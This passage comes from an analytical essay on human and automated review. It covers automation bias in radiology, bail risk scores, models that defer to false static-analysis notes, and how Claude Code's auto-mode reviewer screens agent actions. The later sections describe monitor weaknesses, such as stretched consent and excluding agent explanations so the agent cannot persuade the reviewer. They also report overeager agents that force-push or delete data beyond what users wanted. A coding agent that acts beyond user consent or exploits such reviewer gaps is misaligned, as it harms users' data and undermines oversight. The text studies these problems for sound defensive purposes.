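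Cancelling every stale approval has a similar drawback. If the engineer corrects three typing errors one after another, the analyst may have to approve the same script four times, and she is unlikely to read it as carefully the fourth time as the first. Showing her only what has changed since her last approval would help. The office could also keep the approval after minor edits to the documentation and cancel it whenever the list of columns changes.

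Software also can't check many important conditions. A program can refuse a warrant request that has no lead report attached, but it can't judge whether a witness statement is independent of the software's match. Refusing the request makes someone attach the report, but a person still has to read it.

Blocks can also do harm. In the hospital trial, a near-complete block on one drug combination delayed treatment for four patients. Even when a delay is harmless at first, a blocked case needs an owner. The many abandoned pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* suggest that a waiting case can easily become a refusal that nobody decided on. If the company's website fails at night, an engineer may have to merge a repair before any reviewer is awake. A rule without exceptions would encourage him to bypass it secretly. It is safer to provide an official bypass that records his name and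 reason and sends the change to a reviewer the next morning.

A block is easiest to justify when it comes just before a step that is hard to undo and enforces a condition that somebody can check. Detroit still lets detectives search for a face and follow up a lead, which they can drop if it comes to nothing, but it requires the evidence and the two signatures before an arrest. The data office could likewise let the engineer revise his script as often as he likes, but have the program inspect the columns when he tries to send the file.

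## How seeing a recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

The head of data sees the scanner's result before he opens a file. Under Detroit's new rules, the two commanders know that the software matched a face before they weigh the other evidence. Such reviewers may follow a wrong recommendation or reject a correct one. Most experiments on this come from radiology, where researchers can show many doctors the same image and compare their answers with a known diagnosis.

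### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The researchers simulated the system and controlled its suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

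| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for two or three on average, and very experienced ones for five or six. Experience made a clear difference when the suggested category was too high. In these cases, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The experienced radiologists had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

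The gap between the last two columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the right ones probably raised accuracy. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% on their own, for example, a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 20 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 40. The system would then improve their average as long as it was wrong less than about a third of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the results directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

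Smaller experiments have found similar effects, mostly in less experienced doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists a language model's estimates of cancer risk. The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Early-stage trainees accounted for most of the fall in diagnostic accuracy.

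### Where readers look

Screening software can also fail to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of missed cancers and false marks on ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later, they examined the same mammograms with commercial software that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 10 to 100. The set deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked.

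Without the software, the median reader caught 10 of the 14 cancers that the software missed (71%). With it, the median reader caught between five and six (39%). On cases that the software wrongly marked, the median reader did better with the software, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had seen something suspicious there without the software, but only two did with it. A low score on an area that already looked suspicious may have reassured the others, which could explain why wrong marks seemed to help.

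The readers may instead have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, whatever the software marked, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The experiment can't rule this out, because everyone read without the software first and there was no control group that read twice without it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support also lowered sensitivity (the share of cancers caught, also called recall) by 7% and raised specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) by 28%. The average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

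The eye-tracking results show smaller differences. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without the software. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. On the wrongly marked cases, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain why readers caught so many fewer cancers. Readers may have looked at many of the tumours and, seeing no mark, judged them harmless.

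*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding no change in eye movements when the software was right. The mammogram readers couldn't know in advance when it was right, so the difference between those cases and the ones it got wrong may depend on the images as much as on trust in the software.

Directing a reviewer's attention can be useful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. But this means a cancer in an unmarked area gets less attention. In the data office, a head of data who goes straight to the column the scanner flagged will check it quickly, but he may never notice the phone numbers in an unflagged comments column.

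Taib and his co-workers advise companies to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss wrong marks, but they warn against simply adding marks. According to AuntMinnie, cases with no marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, and cases with four or more took 34 seconds.

### When reviewers give good advice too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether radiologists make good use of advice that is usually better than their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI model's estimate of how likely each disease was, with the patient's clinical history (which the model did not have), or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

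The model agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average and slowed the radiologists by 4%. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the model lacked.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the model was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that there was no disease.

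Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. The first is giving the model's evidence too little weight compared with one's own, which they call automation neglect. The second is treating the model's opinion as independent when both the model and the radiologist have looked at the same X-ray. In simplified form, their equation is:

odds after seeing the prediction = (own odds)^d × (strength of the model's evidence)^b

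An ideal reader gives full weight to both the model's prediction (b = 1) and their own information (d = 1), counting only what the model adds to what they already know. In automation neglect, a reader gives the model's prediction less weight than their own information (b < d).

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Taken alone, the model's prediction would justify multiplying those odds by four, which would raise the probability to 50%. But the model reacted to the same shadow, so multiplying by four would count the shadow twice. The prediction may justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 27%.

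If the radiologist avoids this mistake but gives the model half the proper weight (b = 0.5), the multiplier is the square root of 1.5 and the answer is 23%. This is too low, but closer to the correct 27% than the original 20% was. Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone still leaves a reader better off with the prediction than without it, but double counting can make the reader worse off. Double counting may also explain why unsure predictions did harm. An estimate of 40% sounds like a warning if the disease is rare, but it is reassuring to a radiologist who has seen an obvious shadow and expected the model to report 90%.

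The data office could make the same mistake. If the scanner and the head of data both react to a column called "customer_id", their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have relied on the name without checking the column's contents. The photo lineup in the Williams case had a similar flaw, since the consultant worked from the same video as the software.

These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because a radiologist can give a good model too little weight on average and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong. The advice also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested category, which they could simply accept, while Agarwal's saw probabilities and had to form their own.

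Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to combine the model's prediction with their own information properly, most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the prediction. A data office could try this by letting the scanner clear obvious cases and hiding its score on uncertain ones, but nobody would then check the scanner's confident mistakes. The study also used an academic model from 2019 and measured accuracy against specialists' opinion, which is not proof of disease, so the best division of work could be quite different elsewhere.

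The problem extends beyond radiology. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while teams did better when they had to create something. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people usually made the results worse. An approval step is a decision task, so adding an approver to a good detector may not improve the decisions.

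### Departures from a risk score in court

In some courts, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It is hard to tell whether a judge who departs from the score has made a mistake. If the judge releases someone with a high score, the court learns whether the defendant returns for trial, but if the judge detains someone with a low score, nobody learns what the defendant would have done. Agarwal and colleagues call this "selective labels" problem a central difficulty in observational research on bail and medicine.

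Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores and a judge detains ten of them. Of the 90 released, five fail to return to court. Court records can't show how many of the ten would have failed to return if released, so the low failure rate among the 90 doesn't show that the judge was right to override the score for the ten.

This problem is easier for data offices because a refused file still exists. Specialists can inspect a sample of refused and approved requests without knowing what the scanner or the head of data decided. Agarwal and colleagues similarly asked specialists to diagnose every patient, whatever the original radiologist had concluded.

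### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to ask for it before showing the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested techniques of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The techniques reduced over-reliance on the AI significantly more than explaining its recommendation alone did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better. The techniques worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least effective for an approver who wants to get through the queue.

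Another technique is to ask people why the suggestion might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the techniques that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

A small experiment with radiologists was less encouraging about judging cases before seeing the recommendation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and his co-workers in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms with AI advice. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they judged first, they changed a correct answer to the wrong recommendation in 33.9%.

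Judging first therefore made almost no difference. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because some of the errors in the advice-first cases might have happened without any advice, whereas the judge-first figure counts only correct answers that changed. If anything, judging first did worse than it appears. But with only six radiologists, a moderate benefit is still possible.

People who judge a case before seeing advice can still benefit when the advice is correct. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's answer and a heatmap (a coloured overlay showing which areas influenced the AI), and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. On these figures, the feedback would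 improve average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time for all participants together, or about 42% for students.

The main drawback of judging requests before seeing the scanner's result is the time it takes. The head of data now spends three minutes on each of the scanner's 65 flags, a little over three hours a year. Judging all 1,000 requests first would take him 50 hours. He could judge first only on the flagged requests, but he would still miss the four dangerous ones the scanner passes. To have a chance of catching those, he would have to review at least some unflagged requests without knowing that the scanner had passed them.

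Having the reviewer judge before he sees the scanner's result also leaves a useful record. If the form stores both his first and final answers, an auditor can count how often he changed his answer after seeing the result and check whether those changes were correct. Pesapane's team likewise recommends documenting the radiologist's impression before the AI's advice appears.

### Explanations that are easy to check

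The radiologists in the Milan experiment later read the mammograms again, with heatmaps added to explain the AI's recommendations. When the advice came first, they followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases, down from 36.1% without the heatmaps. The drop was largest among the least experienced, from 41.7% to 20.0%. When the radiologists judged first, they changed a correct answer in 17.2% of cases, down from 33.9%.

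On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, the radiologists were 90.1% accurate with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% without any aid, so the heatmaps evidently did not make them reject correct advice wholesale. However, each radiologist had already read the mammograms twice before using the heatmaps. Although at least a month separated the sessions, practice with the cases or the software could explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope gives no reading times, so it is unclear how much time the heatmaps added.

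*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI in some experiments and reduced it in others. They reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the whole task. A fluent explanation that is hard to check may make a wrong answer more convincing.

If the scanner reports "column 7 contains phone numbers", the head of data can check column 7 in seconds. If it reports "low risk, based on the overall structure of the data", he can't test the claim without inspecting the whole file, and the explanation may only make him feel that someone has already inspected it. An explanation of why the scanner passed a file is particularly hard to check, because he would have to confirm that no column contains anything the scanner should have flagged.

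Even when people have time to check a wrong answer, they may become more confident in it. In the second of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research the claims online. One group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to do this research. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. A head of data who uses the scanner's own report to decide which columns to check may be in a similar position.

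### Training, pay and accountability

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had more preparation than most approvers get. They learned how researchers had developed the model and how its accuracy compared with radiologists', looked at 50 example cases with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Even so, the radiologists combined the model's predictions badly with their own judgement. The training may have helped somewhat, but the experiment can't show this because it did not compare trained with untrained radiologists.

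Pesapane's team suggests teaching radiologists about common AI errors and reviewing cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed. This may be better training than explaining how the model works. In the data office, the head of data could spend an hour going through 20 old requests, including some the scanner misjudged, and find out after each one whether he should have followed the scanner. The main risk is that he learns to distrust it. If he sees ten mistakes in 20 training cases, he may start rejecting correct clearances in his daily work, where only 4 in 935 are wrong. The trainer should tell him that the sample contains far more mistakes than usual.

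Agarwal and colleagues also offered a randomly selected group of the radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy. The offer made no significant difference to the effect of the AI's predictions. These were paid professionals who performed about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so a lack of effort was probably not the main problem.

Dratsch suggested that making people feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. Pilots whom researchers made accountable did no better on average than other pilots. Signing an approval takes only a few seconds, but an approver who fears blame may reject good requests.

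### Arguments for both answers

If people tend to look for reasons to agree with a recommendation, a system could also give them the best argument against it. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 online participants who answered difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half started chatting straight away.

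Participants spent extra time reading two arguments before each conversation. This improved their accuracy on questions that the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage, which suggests that they also rejected more of the model's right answers.

A model that is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one. If seeing both arguments led people to reject an extra 30% of the wrong answers, also rejecting an extra 10% of the right ones would cancel the benefit. Rejecting right answers becomes a bigger problem as a model improves, because there are more of them. Recchia and colleagues therefore compare such methods with accepting every answer the model gives, which would have scored 75% here.

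But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and an approver may have good reason not to. The scanner correctly passes 931 harmless requests and wrongly passes four dangerous ones. Suppose it also printed the best argument against sharing each file, and as a result the head of data stopped one more dangerous request but delayed 1% of the harmless ones. He would make more mistakes overall, because he would prevent one leak but needlessly delay about nine requests. Leaving aside his reading time, printing the arguments would still be worthwhile if a leak did more than about nine times as much harm as a delay.

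Questioning a model may help people less than earlier research suggested. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the success may have come simply from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, as the analyst might if she remembers that loyalty-card numbers can be traced to customers' names.

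### Models that review code with a tool

A model that reviews cases with the help of another program is in the same position as the head of data with his scanner. The main experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 preprint, tested how far models defer to a static-analysis tool, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. The researchers used pairs of short functions, one with a security flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. A model saw one function at a time, with notes from the tool, and had to judge whether the function was vulnerable or safe.

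The researchers falsified some of the notes. They wrote false assurances, which described a missing safety check as present, and false alarms, which described a present check as missing. The model could detect either kind by reading the function. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations for the first four model set-ups.

| Model | Flaws found with true notes | Flaws found with false assurances | Repaired functions cleared with true notes | Repaired functions cleared with false alarms |
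|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances clearly misled deepseek-chat. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger, but it rests on only 29 functions and could be due to chance. False alarms did not lower accuracy for any of the four models and significantly improved it for two. In a later test of seven more models, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, false assurances significantly lowered four models' detection of flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly harm any of the seven.

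The models' written answers suggest why. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the model usually went to the relevant line, found the check and dismissed the note. When a note claimed that a check was present, the model often repeated the claim and moved on. By an automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could have detected more of the false assurances during review. Qwen-plus, by contrast, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. Kimi-k2.6 disputed both about equally, and neither kind of note changed its judgement.

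This resembles the results of Taib and colleagues, whose readers coped with the software's wrong marks but missed more cancers when it marked nothing. The two errors aren't identical, since an unmarked area doesn't imply that the software checked it. In both cases, though, reviewers seem to have given too little scrutiny to what looked safe.

False alarms can mislead human reviewers, however. Wrong marks on brain scans strongly affected inexperienced readers, and inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study tended to follow suggestions that were too high. The difference may be how easily the reviewer can check the flag. A safety check is either in the code or not, so a model can usually tell whether it is there. An inexperienced radiologist who looks again at a marked artery sees a real bulge and may not know that it is a harmless variation. In the data office, a false alarm about a missing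 column would probably do little damage, but one about whether a combination of columns could identify someone might lead the reviewer to reject a good request.

The remedies also gave mixed results. On the first set of functions, presenting assurances as claims the model still had to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 64% to 82%. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not help, because the model didn't use it. Removing all assurances lowered detection by ten percentage points when the notes were true. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes did little to counter false assurances, a result similar to that for the radiologists in Milan who judged first.

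A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second call gave the verdict after seeing which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat detected under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84% but lost five points when the notes were true, and either change could be due to chance. Showing the refuted claims worked better than removing them without saying so.

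The experiment used short C and C++ functions in isolation, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning, so models in stronger set-ups may check more on their own. The notes were also artificial, and a real tool's false assurances could be harder to refute. Still, the results are a reason to check an assurance separately before a model relies on it. If the engineer writes "ID columns deleted" in a note, one model call could compare the claim with the file and report "contradicted: column 3 still contains customer IDs" before another call gives a verdict. This doubles the number of calls, but the data office has only 40 conditional approvals a year, so the added expense would be very small.

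## Repeated approvals in coding agents, by people and by model reviewers

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on the user's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so agents often show the proposed command in a permission prompt and wait for the user to approve or reject it. This can happen dozens or hundreds of times a day.

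Suppose the engineer in the data office asks an agent to tidy up his monthly export script. The agent may ask to install a library, run the script, query the customer database and delete an old export. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's default was to ask before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The engineer could answer each prompt, approve a whole type of command in advance, or switch the prompts off. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that Anthropic added "auto mode" in March 2026. In this mode, a model reviewer approves or blocks each action in the user's place. OpenAI added a similar option to Codex in April.

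### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click through commands by reflex.

The 97% alone is weak evidence of this, as high override rates were for drug alerts, because most prompts probably concern routine commands. The comparison with plans adds a little evidence, because it shows that users object to some of what Claude proposes. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while they have no reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

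Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all approval prompts or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was hard to judge because it showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

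In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code.

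Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers reporting their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general. Still, the results give organisations little reason to expect that telling staff about recent incidents will make them read the prompts.

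### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A direct test of attention needs a prompt that the user should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

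The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
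| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. The drop is consistent with alert fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been working faster or less carefully from the start.

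Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Giving programmers more breaks or fewer prompts might raise the share they catch from 5% back to 17%, which would still be poor. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

### What a second human check would add

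Using both reviewers, with a person approving whatever the model lets through, would have stopped 943 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone and 13.6% for the person alone. Adding the person to the model catches about six more per thousand dangerous commands, but the person also has to answer every prompt for the harmless ones.

The testers were also less useful on the commands the model missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have blocked about 13.6% of those 116 commands, or 16, but they blocked only six. Some of the missed commands probably looked harmless to both the model and the testers. A second reviewer who works from the same text tends to miss the same things, so the reviewer's catch rate across all cases overstates how much they add.

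The testers caught only six of the 116 commands, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11% by chance alone. At 11%, the person would catch about 13 of the 116, and the two reviewers together would stop about 90%, so the conclusion holds for people who behave like these testers. But this range assumes that the 116 commands were separate tests. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the six catches might all concern one or two of them.

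The count also doesn't measure how people would do in a different arrangement. The testers did not know what the model had decided. A programmer who knows the model has already approved a command may look less carefully, like the students who missed events when their monitoring aid stayed silent. But he may look more carefully if the company shows him three prompts a day instead of a hundred. The study is good evidence against having a person click through everything the model has approved, but it has little bearing on a senior engineer's ten-minute review of a single change to the customer database.

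### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when people let the agent run, and it published these results to support making auto mode the default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* states that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact numbers, though Anthropic's interest in the results doesn't make them wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked for more independent confirmation of another test in the August article.

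The testers were not working on their own code or on a real project, and a programmer whose own files are at risk might well block more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, so the figure could be either too low or too high.

The planted commands may also have favoured the model. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, and because the software inserted them partway through a session, they probably had little to do with the task. A model that compares each command with the user's request should catch these easily. Real accidents more often arise from the task, as when an agent deletes something it judges to be in the way. In an earlier test on 52 real actions of this kind, the model missed 17%.

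A test with a single planted command also can't measure needless blocks, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured needless blocks separately, on its employees' ordinary work, where auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions.

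Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). The 13.6% catch rate it reported for people came from testers answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, which is a different job from reviewing a few important changes. People also seem to want to be asked about important changes. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The engineer in the data office could let the model reviewer handle library installations and personally review any command that writes to the customer database or sends a file outside the company.

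### The two stages of Anthropic's reviewer

Auto mode began as an option for business teams, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on its individual and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while automated runs still started in manual mode. So many users now get a model reviewer without choosing one.

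Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews a coding agent's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, partly because programmers can inspect and undo such edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The explanations are left out so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse at catching dangerous actions, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's own account more influence.

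The review has two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and confirms or lifts the block. Anthropic measured the effect using 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 "overeager" ones, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted.

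| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then step-by-step review | 0.4% | 17% |

The step-by-step review looks only at actions the filter has blocked, so it can't catch dangerous ones the filter let through. It reduces false blocks but increases misses, because it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked. On 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts false blocks from 850 to 40. If there were also ten dangerous actions, it would let about one more through. That action could do more harm than 810 interruptions if it erased the customer database, but much less if it deleted a temporary file.

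The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the reviewer to catch.

A false block does less harm here than in a hospital. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and the user takes over the approvals. Users therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts should need a decision.

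### Consent stretched beyond its scope

Anthropic found that in most of the reviewer's misses, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the code and can erase other people's work. The reviewer detects the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic calls such requests and earlier approvals "approval-shaped evidence".

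The same thing can easily happen in the data office. The head of data approves sending version 3 of the purchases export, without the ID columns, to one university. A month later, an agent prepares version 4 for a second university, and his approval is still in the record. The approval is genuine, recent, and about the same kind of data, but it covers only one file for one recipient on one condition. A reviewer that looks only for the word "approved" will miss all three limits. A similar problem occurs when GitHub keeps an approval after the code has changed.

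The reviewer should not be told to ignore consent, because deleting a file is dangerous if the agent thought of it but fine if the user specifically asked for it. Anthropic tested a version of the reviewer that was given only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had explicitly requested. Anthropic also tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but reports finding no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

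Another approach is to narrow the consent when the user gives it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if Codex's model reviewer denies an action, the user can override the denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry in the same context. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action. This leaves little room to apply the user's consent to other actions, but it means another interruption each time. Codex also lets users approve a type of action for a whole session, as OpenAI (2026) notes in an account of its own set-up.

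Software that learns from a user's habits could extend consent even further. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who has said yes 50 times may just be tired. They also recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The engineer's agent may have permission to delete files in the export folder, but he didn't necessarily intend it to delete last month's export.

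Asking users to write rules in advance has not worked well so far. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approving each action, letting a model decide, and writing a policy about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either other method, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. People who write a general rule consent to cases they haven't seen yet, so they can easily allow more than they meant to.

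### When one agent gives work to another

Agents often give parts of a large task to other agents. The user talks only to the main agent, which writes the instructions for the others. In each of those agents' records, the instructions appear where a user's message would normally be. A reviewer that reads the record to find out what the user wanted will therefore mistake the main agent's decisions for the user's.

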